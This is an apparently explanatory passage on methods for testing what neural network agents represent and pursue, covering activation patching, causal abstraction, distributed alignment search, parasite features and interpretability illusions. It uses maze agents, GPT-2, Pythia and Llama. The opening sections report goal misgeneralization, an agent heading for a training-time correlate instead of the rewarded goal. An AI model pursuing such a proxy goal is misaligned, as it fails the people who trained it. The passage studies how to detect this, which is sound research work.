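The experiment closest to the coin and the flag used a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach cheese that was always in the top-right part of a randomly generated maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied one of these agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters trained only on mazes with cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. Touching the cheese earns the reward, so the cheese is the cause and the corner is a correlate.

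They first studied the agent's behaviour by putting the cheese elsewhere in about 5,000 mazes and looking at *decision squares*, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In many of the others it went to the corner, and occasionally it reached neither.

The layout of the maze helped to predict the agent's choice, so the agent was not choosing at random. A statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The distances were from the cheese to the corner and from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and along the path. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close. The straight-line distance still improved predictions after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, although only the steps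 would matter to an ideal agent. The three distances explain only part of the agent's behavior, since the model's predictions were still sometimes wrong.

The network is *convolutional*, meaning that its layers arrange activations into grids, called channels, that roughly preserve the layout of the image. About halfway through, it has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, or 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found 11 with high activations at the position of the cheese.

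To test whether the agent used these channels, they patched activations from other mazes into all 11 and recorded how often the agent's likeliest action at the decision square changed. Over 200 mazes, it changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the source maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The second condition serves as the "neither moved" source. The 29-point gap is good evidence that the agent acts on the cheese's position through these channels. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry something else, such as the layout of the walls.

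Moving the cheese often leaves the best action at a given square unchanged, and this agent sometimes ignores cheese anyway, so 40% isn't necessarily low. A better benchmark than 100% would be how often the action changed when the researchers moved the real cheese to the same places.

A stricter comparison gave weaker results. In 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues measured the average change in the action probabilities over every open square.

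| Channels patched | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had more effect when the cheese moved, as the hypothesis predicts. But most of their effect remained when the cheese did not move. The researchers acknowledge that this result is weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's position. They add that an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones.

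### Steering with one activation

Mini and colleagues also set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 by hand, as if there were cheese at the matching place in the maze. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. They had tuned the size of the edit on one maze, and it worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner.

The score for each edit was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct steps on the direct path to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average score was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for an edit to all 11 channels. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.65 means the agent has about a 1% chance of reaching the target without a wrong step, although it can take a wrong step and still arrive.

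Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

They also tried adding and subtracting activation vectors. Subtracting a "cheese vector" (activations with the cheese present minus activations without it) made the agent much less likely to seek cheese, but adding the vector had no effect. Adding a "top-right vector" drew the agent towards the top-right corner, but subtracting it did not drive the agent away. A tester who tried only the ineffective operation in either case would have wrongly concluded that the vector was irrelevant.

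This agent represented the cause and acted on it in most mazes, but still often went to the corner, so it follows both the cause and the correlate, depending on context. The same could happen in the arena. If an agent's margin were (3/d) × C + F, where d is the distance to the coin, it would follow the coin when d was below 3 and the flag when d was above 3. A tester who patched only in small arenas would conclude that it follows the coin, and one who patched only in large arenas would conclude that it follows the flag. Testers should therefore repeat the four-way test at different distances, and vary anything else that might change the agent's preference.

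Mini and colleagues found channels for the cheese but not for the corner. They also did not find the part of the network that determines which of the two the agent heads for.

### Follow-ups on the maze and on a game with keys

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a forum post, examines the same agent's last convolutional layer. It compares activations in two mazes that differ by a single wall, which changes the first step towards the cheese from "up" to "right". Channel 121's activations differed sharply between the two mazes, and its total activation was high when the way to the cheese led up.

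The author then took 1,000 familiar mazes and 1,000 unfamiliar ones in which the mouse was at a decision square and the channel's total was above 30.

| Position of the cheese | Way to the cheese was up | Mouse's likeliest move was up |
|---|---|---|
| In the top-right 5 × 5 squares, as in training | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Elsewhere | 39.1% | 95.1% |

"The cheese is up" and "go up" describe the channel equally well in the familiar mazes, but only "go up" describes it in the others. A tester who patched this channel using only familiar mazes could easily have mistaken it for a cheese detector.

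Setting the channel to zero raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The test used 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up rarely helps. The edited agent succeeded where the original had failed in 15.7% of all the mazes, and failed where the original had succeeded in 3.5%. This shows that the channel pushes the mouse up, but it doesn't explain why the channel is active on the way to the corner. The author suggests that many such components each push the mouse in a direction and that the final layers add up the pushes.

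Other agents may not have separate channels for each target. In Heist, a game from the same collection as the maze, an agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in order and then a gem. In one experiment, the network used largely the same channels for all four objects, and the level of activation indicated which one to pursue, so a search for a "green key channel" would have missed how the network encoded its target. When the objects were all freely reachable, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go to the green key first 94% of the time.

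In the same agent, strongly negative activations covered the areas it still had to visit. Another edit set these activations to zero in three arms of a four-armed maze, and the agent went down the remaining arm every time, even though all the paths were open. The zeros were within the activations' normal range. Most successful edits to single channels needed values far outside that range, so they are weaker evidence about how the agent normally chooses.

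### When another copy hides the effect

Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that carried the cheese's position, and evidence of more. Such redundancy can make an important site look unimportant, or make one of several important sites look like the only one.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, gives an example that works well in the arena. An agent has two copies of the coin's side and goes right if their sum is positive. Each copy contributes −½ when the coin is on the left and +1 when it is on the right. In a scene with the coin on the left:

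| Change | Sum | Action |
|---|---|---|
| None | −½ − ½ = −1 | Left |
| Patch one copy from a "coin right" scene | 1 − ½ = +½ | Right |
| Erase one copy | 0 − ½ = −½ | Left |
| Erase both copies | 0 | No preference |

Each copy appears to control the action when patched but appears dispensable when erased. Khemais proves that the two methods measure different quantities. Patching measures how much a component's contribution differs between the two scenes, while erasing measures the size of its contribution in the base scene. Neither quantity bounds the other.

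Patching can also miss redundant copies. If an agent has three copies of a variable, each equal to −1 or +1, and follows the majority, patching any one of them never changes the action. It does move the margin one third as far as patching all three would, which is another reason not to rely on counting changed actions.

The direction of a patch also matters. Suppose an agent walks forward if either of two detectors responds to a coin. Patching "no coin" into one detector doesn't stop it, but patching "coin" into one detector in an empty scene starts it walking. If the agent instead walks forward only when one detector responds to a coin and another finds the path clear, patching either detector off stops the agent, but patching only one on does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise against treating the two directions as symmetric. Patches that break a behaviour test whether a site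 is necessary for it, and patches that restore the behaviour test whether the site is sufficient.

### When later layers compensate

Even without an exact copy, the rest of the network may make up for a change. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed attention layers, which move information between words, from a language model. Later layers changed their output in response, and in the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, this restored about 70% of the lost score. A tester who looked only at the final output would have seen less than a third of the removed layer's contribution.

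*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-studied case in which the small language model GPT-2 completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads (parts of attention layers) play a large part in supplying the name. Removing all three changed the margin between "Mary" and "John", initially 2.57, by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

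Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup component can look identical to an irrelevant one in every measurement made of it in the intact network. They therefore measure the effect of removing each component both before and after removing the main ones, and rank components by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. The figure fell to about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method was not just responding to damage in general. The tester must already know the main components to use it.

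*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) disputes the idea that backups switch on. It argues that the compensating parts are "counterweights" that oppose the main signal all the time. Suppose a site adds 4 to the margin and a counterweight subtracts 1 in response. Erasing the site also removes the opposition, so the margin falls by 3 instead of 4. Nothing new has become active, although the smaller drop makes it look as if a backup has replaced the missing 1.

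These explanations predict different results for partial changes. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the main signal is weak enough, while a counterweight should respond in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models that judged statements true or false. They measured each change as a dose,

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ,

where v is the new activation, m is the midpoint between its values in the base and source runs, and Δ is the source value minus the base value. A dose of 1 leaves the activation alone, 0 puts it halfway, and −1 is a full patch. Of the 81 components they examined downstream of the main ones, 68 responded roughly in a straight line, and 52 of those were counterweights. They tested only one kind of judgement in these models, plus the name-completion task in GPT-2, where seven of the ten heads they could test behaved as counterweights. That leaves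 room for true backups elsewhere.

The formula also shows why setting an activation to zero can be misleading. Suppose an activation is 4 when the coin is on the left and 6 when it is on the right. Setting it to zero in a "coin left" scene gives a dose of 5, which exaggerates "left". In a "coin right" scene, it gives a dose of −5, far past a full patch to "left". A tester who assumed that zero meant "no information about the coin" would misread both results.

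The tester should therefore compare small effects at single sites with the effect of moving the real coin. If moving the coin usually changes the action but no single patch does, the coin's position probably affects the action through several sites. The tester can then patch sites in groups, or patch one site while holding later components at their normal values to see how much those components compensate. Until the tester has run these checks, failed single patches are not evidence that the agent ignores the coin.

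## Using causal abstraction to test a whole mechanism

Patching one site at a time can give confusing results when an agent combines several pieces of information. For example, it might work out which side the coin is on from which side the flag is on and whether the two are together. *Causal abstraction* can make sense of such results. The tester writes the whole suspected computation as a causal model, then checks whether the network responds to every patch as that model predicts.

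### From a hypothesis to a score

The test has four parts:

1. A causal model of the suspected computation. It has the same inputs and outputs as the network, plus one or more inner variables. For "the agent works out the coin's side and goes there", one inner variable K is enough, with K = C and A = K.
2. An *alignment map*, φ. This function turns the activations h at a site into an equally long list of new coordinates, φ(h), and assigns some of them to each inner variable. It must be invertible, so that the tester can turn edited coordinates back into activations.
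3. Matching interventions. In the causal model, the tester gives K its value from a source scene and leaves the other inputs as they are in the base scene. In the network, the tester gives K's coordinates their values from the source run, converts the result back into activations with φ⁻¹, and lets the later layers compute as usual.
4. A comparison of the two actions over many pairs of scenes.

The score is the *interchange intervention accuracy*:

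IIA = (pairs where the network's action matches the causal model's) / (all pairs tested).

If φ leaves the activations as they are, the third step is ordinary activation patching. The causal model is an exact abstraction of the network only if the two match under every allowed intervention, and IIA estimates how often they do.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task from animal psychology. A network sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs show the same relation: both match or neither does. The suspected computation checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and compares the results. Suppose only the left pair matches in the base run and only the right pair matches in the source run, so the correct answer is "no" in both. If the tester replaces only the left-pair variable in the base run with its value from the source run, the causal model has two mismatched pairs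 and predicts "yes". A network that answers "yes" here cannot be copying its answer from either run.

A hypothesis like A = K passes much more easily. Replacing the whole site makes the agent do whatever it did in the source scene, so a coin-follower scores 100% even if the site also holds the flag, the walls and the lighting.

One variable may also correspond to several activations. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two activations compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). They are equal only when x₁ = x₂, so comparing them is enough to tell whether the left pair matches, but neither is enough alone.

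### Sources that separate the coin from the flag

As with single patches, ordinary source scenes can make a site that holds the flag's side seem to hold the coin's side. The table gives the IIA for such a site in an agent that follows the flag. The false hypothesis that the site holds the coin's side matches the agent's behavior only when both objects are on the same side in the source scene.

| Hypothesis | Ordinary sources | Balanced sources | Distinguishing sources |
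|---|---|---|---|
| The site holds the coin's side (false) | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| The site holds the flag's side (true) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A score of 95% therefore means little unless the sources include enough cases where the rival hypotheses predict different actions.

The choice of pairs can also inflate the score of a site that the agent ignores. If a tester patches such a site in an agent that follows the coin, the agent still goes to the base scene's coin. When 90% of the pairs have the coin on the same side in base and source, the ignored site scores 90%. Testers can avoid this by reporting IIA separately for the pairs where the causal model predicts a change of action.

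### Distributed alignment search

Networks often spread a variable over many activations that also carry other things. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for a rotation of the activations that puts the variable into coordinates of its own. Suppose a coin-follower has the activations

h₁ = 0.8C − 0.6F and h₂ = 0.6C + 0.8F,

and goes right when 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ is positive. That sum equals C, so the agent follows the coin perfectly, but neither activation holds the coin's side alone. On balanced scenes, the coin hypothesis has an IIA of 87.5% if the tester patches h₁ and 62.5% if the tester patches h₂. Rotating the axes by about 37° gives two new coordinates, one equal to C and the other to F, and patching the first gives 100%.

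DAS finds the rotation by training. The tester chooses a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable, then starts from an arbitrary rotation and patches many pairs. After each batch, an optimiser adjusts the rotation to reduce

loss = −(average of log p),

where p is the probability that the patched network gives to the action the causal model predicts. The network's own weights stay fixed. Finally, the tester measures IIA on new pairs.

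Geiger and colleagues report that, in earlier work on the task with two pairs of objects, they could not match the suspected computation to groups of individual activations, but could match it after rotating the activations. A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the tester may have chosen the wrong layer or too few coordinates, or the network may encode the variable in a way that no rotation can isolate.

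### Any algorithm in any network

The definition of causal abstraction does not require a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some limit on the map, the test is close to empty. Any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
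- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with room to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the same answers as the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

The paper proves that transformers, the usual design for language models, satisfy the second condition with probability 1 when their weights are random, if rounding is ignored.

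The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. Every scene produces different activations, so the map can give each scene new coordinates, any one of which identifies the scene. Any coordinate the tester assigns to K therefore determines K's value. If the tester takes K's coordinate from scene 7 and the rest from scene 12, no single scene produces that combination, so the map can send it to any activations not already used. The proof picks activations that lead the later layers to the algorithm's answer for that pair. With 1,000 scenes, there are 999,000 such pairs, and the map contains an answer for each, while the network itself only turns the chosen activations into an output.

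In the arena, two of the conditions limit when the theorem provides a perfect map for a false hypothesis. If an agent encodes both objects and follows the flag, but the coin and flag are together in every scene, "follows the coin" also predicts its ordinary behaviour, so the theorem provides a perfect map for that false hypothesis. Scenes with the objects apart violate the fifth condition, because the agent goes to the flag rather than the coin even without patching. A site that holds only the flag's side violates the second condition. Two sources with the flag on the same side and the coin on opposite sides then produce identical patches, so no map can score above 50% for the coin on balanced sources.

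### What flexible maps did in practice

A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing flexibility, up to reversible neural networks. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations gave much lower IIA at the third layer of a trained network than at earlier layers, which would suggest that later layers no longer hold the two comparisons in a simple form. With the flexible maps, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer. Flexible maps also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

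The researchers also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. As in the GPT-2 experiments, the task was to supply the name of the person who receives something. The suspected algorithm had one inner variable, the order in which the two names appear. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet flexible maps gave an IIA of 100% for untrained models of every size, with random weights.

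A network that cannot do the task can still match an algorithm that can, because IIA counts only runs in which the tester has patched something. Wrong answers in ordinary runs do not lower it. The map learned to make the network output the right name whenever a patch occurred. If IIA is higher than the network's ordinary accuracy, the map may therefore be doing the task itself.

Testing on new pairs did not expose the problem, because the maps still worked on sentences that were not in the fitting data. But IIA was low when the test used names that never appeared in that data, which suggests the maps had learned something about particular names rather than a general rule about their order.

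The scores of simpler maps followed the model's ability more closely. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. A flexible eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training, while linear maps approached 100% only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think this means the model encodes the variable linearly, but say they cannot justify the inference formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

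### More than one algorithm for the same network

Many algorithms can also align with one network, and one algorithm can align with different parts of the same network, as Méloux and colleagues showed in a 2025 result cited by Sutter and colleagues.

For example, an agent in the arena has activations C and F, which give the coin's side and the flag's side as −1 for left and +1 for right, and it goes to the coin. One causal model of this agent has a single inner variable, the coin's side. Another has two, the flag's side and T = C × F, which shows whether the objects are on the same side, and it computes the action as F × T. The map from (C, F) to (F, C × F) is invertible, so the tester can take T from the source and F from the base. The network and the second model then always produce the same action. Both models score 100%, even on balanced scenes.

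Here the ambiguity affects claims about the mechanism, such as whether the flag plays any part in the choice, but not the main question, since both models send the agent to the coin in every ordinary scene. A tester who allowed only rotations would reject the second model, because no rotation can multiply C by F. But the tester would have to assume that networks store their variables linearly, which the test does not establish.

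### Judging a map by what it predicts

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem in the 1980s and 1990s. They argued that on a loose enough definition, a physical system implements almost any computation, because someone can always invent a mapping between the two. Geiger and colleagues see the 2025 theorem as a stronger version of that argument.

They accept the theorem and keep a permissive definition, in which a network implements an algorithm relative to a chosen class of maps. They reply that a true claim of this kind may still explain very little. A good explanation should help predict what the system will do in untested situations or after further training. For instance, a child might correctly judge whether two shapes or two faces are the same. If the child uses a general rule about sameness, it should also work for pairs of arrows.

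Lookup-table maps fail this test because they have no entries for new scenes. The low score with unfamiliar names fits the argument well. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how well language models would do on variants of a task, such as one that gave a price in a different currency.

Their reply is less convincing when they say that the maps in the theorem were strikingly hard to learn, even with reversible networks of many layers. In the main experiments, on pairs of objects, this was true of only one of the three algorithms, the one that copied the first object and did everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. A flexible map could reach over 99% on 1,000 training examples, but no more than 55% on the full training set of 1.28 million. For the other two algorithms, and for the language models,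 the flexible maps could be learned and worked on new examples of the same kind.

Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to results such as Richens and Everitt's, under which a robust agent must contain a causal model. Both guarantee that some internal structure matches a description, but neither restricts the mapping between them. A tester who finds an unrestricted mapping in a well-behaved agent therefore learns little beyond what the agent's behaviour already showed.

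Their emphasis on prediction also gives a reason to prefer a simple model with a few errors over a complicated one with none. Suppose an agent goes to the coin unless it sees a certain yellow lamp, which it mistakes for a coin and goes to instead. "Follows the coin" might have an IIA of 99%, and a model with a special rule for the lamp might have 100%. The simpler model may predict behaviour in new arenas just as well, and it lets the tester call the trip to the lamp a mistake.

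Testers can use this reply to reject maps that only memorise, but it does not settle which maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to depend on the kind of system and the kind of task. They also give no threshold for how well a map must predict. Even a map that generalises to new inputs can link features that the network never links.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) shows that this can happen even with linear maps. In its opening thought experiment, a language model chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Someone adds an activation that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but connects to nothing later in the network, so the model behaves as before. A tester can still choose a direction halfway between this activation and the direction that controls the verb. Patching along that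 halfway direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man moves the activations partly towards "are", so the subject's gender appears to control the verb.

They call the result a *parasite feature*. It combines a direction that separates the inputs into two groups with another direction that steers the output. When the tester replaces one coordinate of a linear map, the activations become

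h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w,

where r is the direction the map reads from and w is the direction it writes to. A rotation forces r and w to be the same. A general linear map requires only r · w = 1, so it can read one feature and write mostly to another.

The same trick works on a coin-follower. Suppose it has a coin activation C and a flag activation F, and only C affects the action. If a map reads F and writes equally to both activations, a difference in the flag changes C. The table gives the IIA on balanced sources for base scenes where the coin and flag are together and for those where they are apart.

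| Activations | Hypothesis | Map | Bases with objects together | Bases with objects apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and F | Follows the coin (true) | None needed | 100% | 100% |
| C and F | Follows the flag (false) | Best rotation | 75% | 50% |
| C and F | Follows the flag (false) | Linear, reads F and writes to both | 100% | 50% |
| C and 5F | Follows the flag (false) | Rotation by 60° | 100% | 50% |

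The false hypothesis scores 100% in the last two rows even if the coin and flag are apart in every source, so they must be apart in the base scenes too. If the bases are ordinary scenes, 95% of which have the objects together, the false hypothesis still scores 97.5%. The last row also shows that a rotation can produce a parasite when the unused activation is much larger than the one that controls the action.

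Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs form two tight, well-separated groups along one direction and another direction affects the output strongly enough. The two directions can be at right angles and concern unrelated features. The researchers prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

In the language model Pythia-1b, a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates was enough to make the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone had some effect but did not align the two features consistently. No researcher would seriously propose that algorithm for English, so this spurious alignment is harmless by itself.

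A second case is more worrying because the hypothesis is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units column to the tens. If the language model Llama-3.1-8B does the same, patching "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work could not find a carry variable using rotations, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

Three further results suggest that this "carry" was a parasite:

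- The same method could make the carry appear to change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% success for each. No sensible method of addition has a carry worth seven.
- Removing the two coordinates from the network lowered its accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random coordinates left it at 99.12% on average (± 0.13), so the drop was slightly larger than chance removals produced but still very small.
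- When the researchers moved the activations around the two-dimensional space, ordinary sums with and without a carry both lay in a neutral region. One direction separated the two groups, and a direction at right angles to it changed the answer.

The comparison case was the subject's number, which the model should use when it chooses a verb. Ordinary singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, and the direction that separated the two kinds of sentence lined up with the direction that steered the verb.

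These results don't prove that Llama-3.1-8B has no carry variable. It might encode one nonlinearly, and other parts of the network might have compensated when the researchers removed the two coordinates. The strongest evidence is probably the success with every other number, because it shows that the method would have given a high score whether or not the model carries.

Parasites can also generalise to new data, so good generalisation is only a limited answer to the triviality theorem. In another experiment, the model read a short review and judged it positive or negative. The researchers fitted a map that linked this judgement to the review's topic, food or entertainment, which should have no bearing on whether a review is positive. They then tested the map with nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in the fitting data. Patches between topics still made the target judgement about 37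 times more likely relative to the alternative.

Geiger and colleagues could reply that the hypothesis still fails to predict the unpatched model, which classifies reviews by their adjectives. This is a good answer for the reviews and for gender and verbs, but not for the carry, because the standard method of addition correctly predicts almost all of the model's ordinary answers. When a false mechanism correctly predicts the model's behaviour, a tester needs evidence from inside the network that does not depend on the fitted map alone.

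### Variables that occupy several activations

Two searches may find different coordinates for the coin, whether they are run on the same agent or on two agents trained separately. These results don't necessarily conflict. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider variables that each occupy a *block* of coordinates, and ask how much the coordinates can change without changing what interventions on the blocks mean.

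Any invertible change within a block is provably always safe, and so is moving coordinates to new positions, provided the tester keeps track of which block is which. Any change that does not reduce to these breaks at least one causal model that could be built on the blocks.

When a change of coordinates mixes blocks, a fixed setting for one variable can become a rule that depends on another. Suppose the coin and flag have one coordinate each, and a tester replaces the coin's coordinate with T, which records whether the two objects are together. Setting the coin to "left" now means setting T to "together" if the flag is on the left and "apart" if it is on the right. The tester also needs both coordinates to work out where the coin is.

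The guarantee covers every causal model on the blocks, so a particular model may still hold after a change that mixes them. For example, if the model uses only whether two activations in a block are equal, flipping both doesn't change whether they are equal, even if the decision to flip depends on another block.

Zaghw and colleagues also ran a small experiment with networks that compress and reconstruct artificial data. They trained one reference network and ten others, and kept the four of the ten that reconstructed the data well enough. They edited a whole block in the reference network to change one underlying quantity, then transferred the edit to those four. The outputs were close to the correct altered data, with a normalised error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction.

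This is a reason for someone testing an agent to patch whole blocks, and to compare blocks rather than single coordinates across training runs. It does not protect against parasites, because the theory assumes that the tester already knows the blocks and has a correct causal model. A map that reads the flag and writes to the coin mixes the two blocks, but the tester would need to know where the blocks are to detect this, and finding them is the purpose of the search.

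### Running the test on an agent

These results suggest the following procedure for the arena:

1. Run the agent without patches on scenes with the coin and flag apart. Reject any causal model that predicts the wrong actions there, and report the agent's ordinary accuracy beside every IIA.
2. Choose the layer, the number of coordinates and the kind of map before looking at the scores. Try the raw activations first, then a rotation, and use a more flexible map only if these fail. Report the results for all of them.
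3. Fit the map on one set of scenes and test it on scenes of a different kind, with new backgrounds or larger arenas. Include scenes with the coin and flag apart among both the bases and the sources.
4. Fit the same kind of map to untrained networks of the same design and compare the scores, as with probes.
5. Fit the rival hypothesis with equal effort, along with one that is clearly absurd, such as "the agent goes left when the wall is blue".
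6. Remove the coordinates that the map found and check whether the agent still reaches the coin, bearing in mind that redundant copies can hide the effect.

The fifth step can change what a high score means. Suppose the coin hypothesis scores 97% and the flag hypothesis 95%, each on its own set of 200 pairs. The difference is about one standard error, so the tester has no good evidence for the coin over the flag. If the flag instead scores 60% and the absurd hypothesis 52%, the map probably isn't flexible enough to produce whatever result the tester wants.

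When a rotation fails, researchers can still try a more expressive map. Sutter, Yao and colleagues still recommend such maps for hard tasks, since networks may well use representations that rotations cannot isolate, but they ask for stricter checks on what the maps find. One such check tests whether the patch works through a *hidden pathway*, a route that natural inputs do not activate.

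## Checking that a successful intervention reveals the network's own mechanism

A patch can produce the predicted action by a route that the agent never uses in ordinary scenes. Suppose a coin-follower has three activations, h₁ = C, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = C, where C is the coin's side. Its margin in favour of "right" is

m = 2h₂ + h₃.

The coin's side affects the action through h₃. Nothing later in the network uses h₁. A nonzero h₂ would affect later parts of the network, but h₂ is zero in every scene.

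A tester who doesn't know this studies a site that contains only h₁ and h₂. They could patch along the diagonal between the two axes, taking the sum h₁ + h₂ from the source scene and keeping the difference h₁ − h₂ from the base scene. The table shows the results when the coin is on the left in the base and on the right in the source.

| Change | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Margin | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
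| None | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Left |
| Patch h₁ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Left |
| Patch h₂ | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Left |
| Patch both | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Left |
| Patch along the diagonal | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 | Right |
| Move the real coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | Right |

The diagonal patch converts a difference in h₁, which has no effect on the action, into a value of h₂ that no scene produces. This hidden pathway through h₂ gives the patch an IIA of 100%, so the site seems to control the action. If h₁ held the flag's side instead, the same patch would make this coin-following agent appear to follow the flag, much as a parasite feature does.

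### The dispute over illusory patches

The example adapts one from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), which reports the effect in GPT-2 and calls it an interpretability illusion. The task was again name completion, and the researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a single direction that encodes which of the two names comes first.

They searched the hidden activations of an MLP layer, which processes each word position separately, and the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Earlier work had found that this MLP layer contributed little to the task. It has 3,072 hidden activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect. If a direction is genuine, removing the part of it that lies in these disconnected dimensions should make little difference. No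 part of the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so there they removed the part of the direction that three important attention heads do not read.

| What they patched | Average fall in margin | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
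| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the MLP direction removed nearly half the margin, although patching the whole layer slightly increased it. The arena example showed the same pattern. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the effect does not depend on anything the layer learned. They expect such directions in most MLP layers between two parts of a network that communicate through the residual stream. They advise searching in the residual stream itself, where no route at that word position can bypass the patch.

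Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the removal test also rejects genuine directions. If the tester treats all three activations in the arena example as one site, h₃ is the genuine direction, and patching it moves the margin from −1 to +1. But h₃ is not at right angles to every direction the output ignores. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with what is left moves the margin only from −1 to −0.6, which is 20% of the full effect.

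The same calculation leaves 40% of the effect for the diagonal, so here the test removes more of the genuine direction's effect than of the illusory one's. Rescaling what is left to length 1 doesn't help, because both directions then keep their full effect. The problem arises partly because there is only one output, which makes every direction the same after the removal. When the site contains only h₁ and h₂, the test works perfectly, because the diagonal patch does nothing without h₁. The result therefore depends on where the tester draws the boundary of the site. Makelov and colleagues accept this, and reply that attention heads and MLP layers do different enough jobs to be sensible boundaries.

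Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. They reproduced the main result, with an IIA of about 4% in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream, but they interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything. A large percentage fall in the margin can come from a very small change in probability. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the margin falls by about half and the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a fall of nearly half still matters, because three such components together would switch the answer.

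A second experiment in the 2023 paper changed the facts a model stated, for instance making a larger GPT-2 place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues point out that the experiment fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only return the source's answer, and it would probably fail on other facts.

The two sides later came closer to agreeing. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS and co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). That version adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, since the name-completion tests used names and sentence templates that were not in the search's training data.

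Wu and colleagues would still call these results discoveries about the geometry of activations, not illusions. For a tester studying what an agent does in ordinary scenes, the label matters less than whether the patched run depends on activations that no scene produces.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

Patches very often produce unnatural activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this for patches of individual activations. Suppose the natural values of two activations fill a disc of radius r around zero. Taking the first activation from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. The only shapes without such a pair of points are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The researchers also measured three common kinds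 of edit in language models, including DAS, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

This divergence is often harmless. Changing an activation has no effect if later layers don't use it, or if they use only its sign and the change affects only its size.

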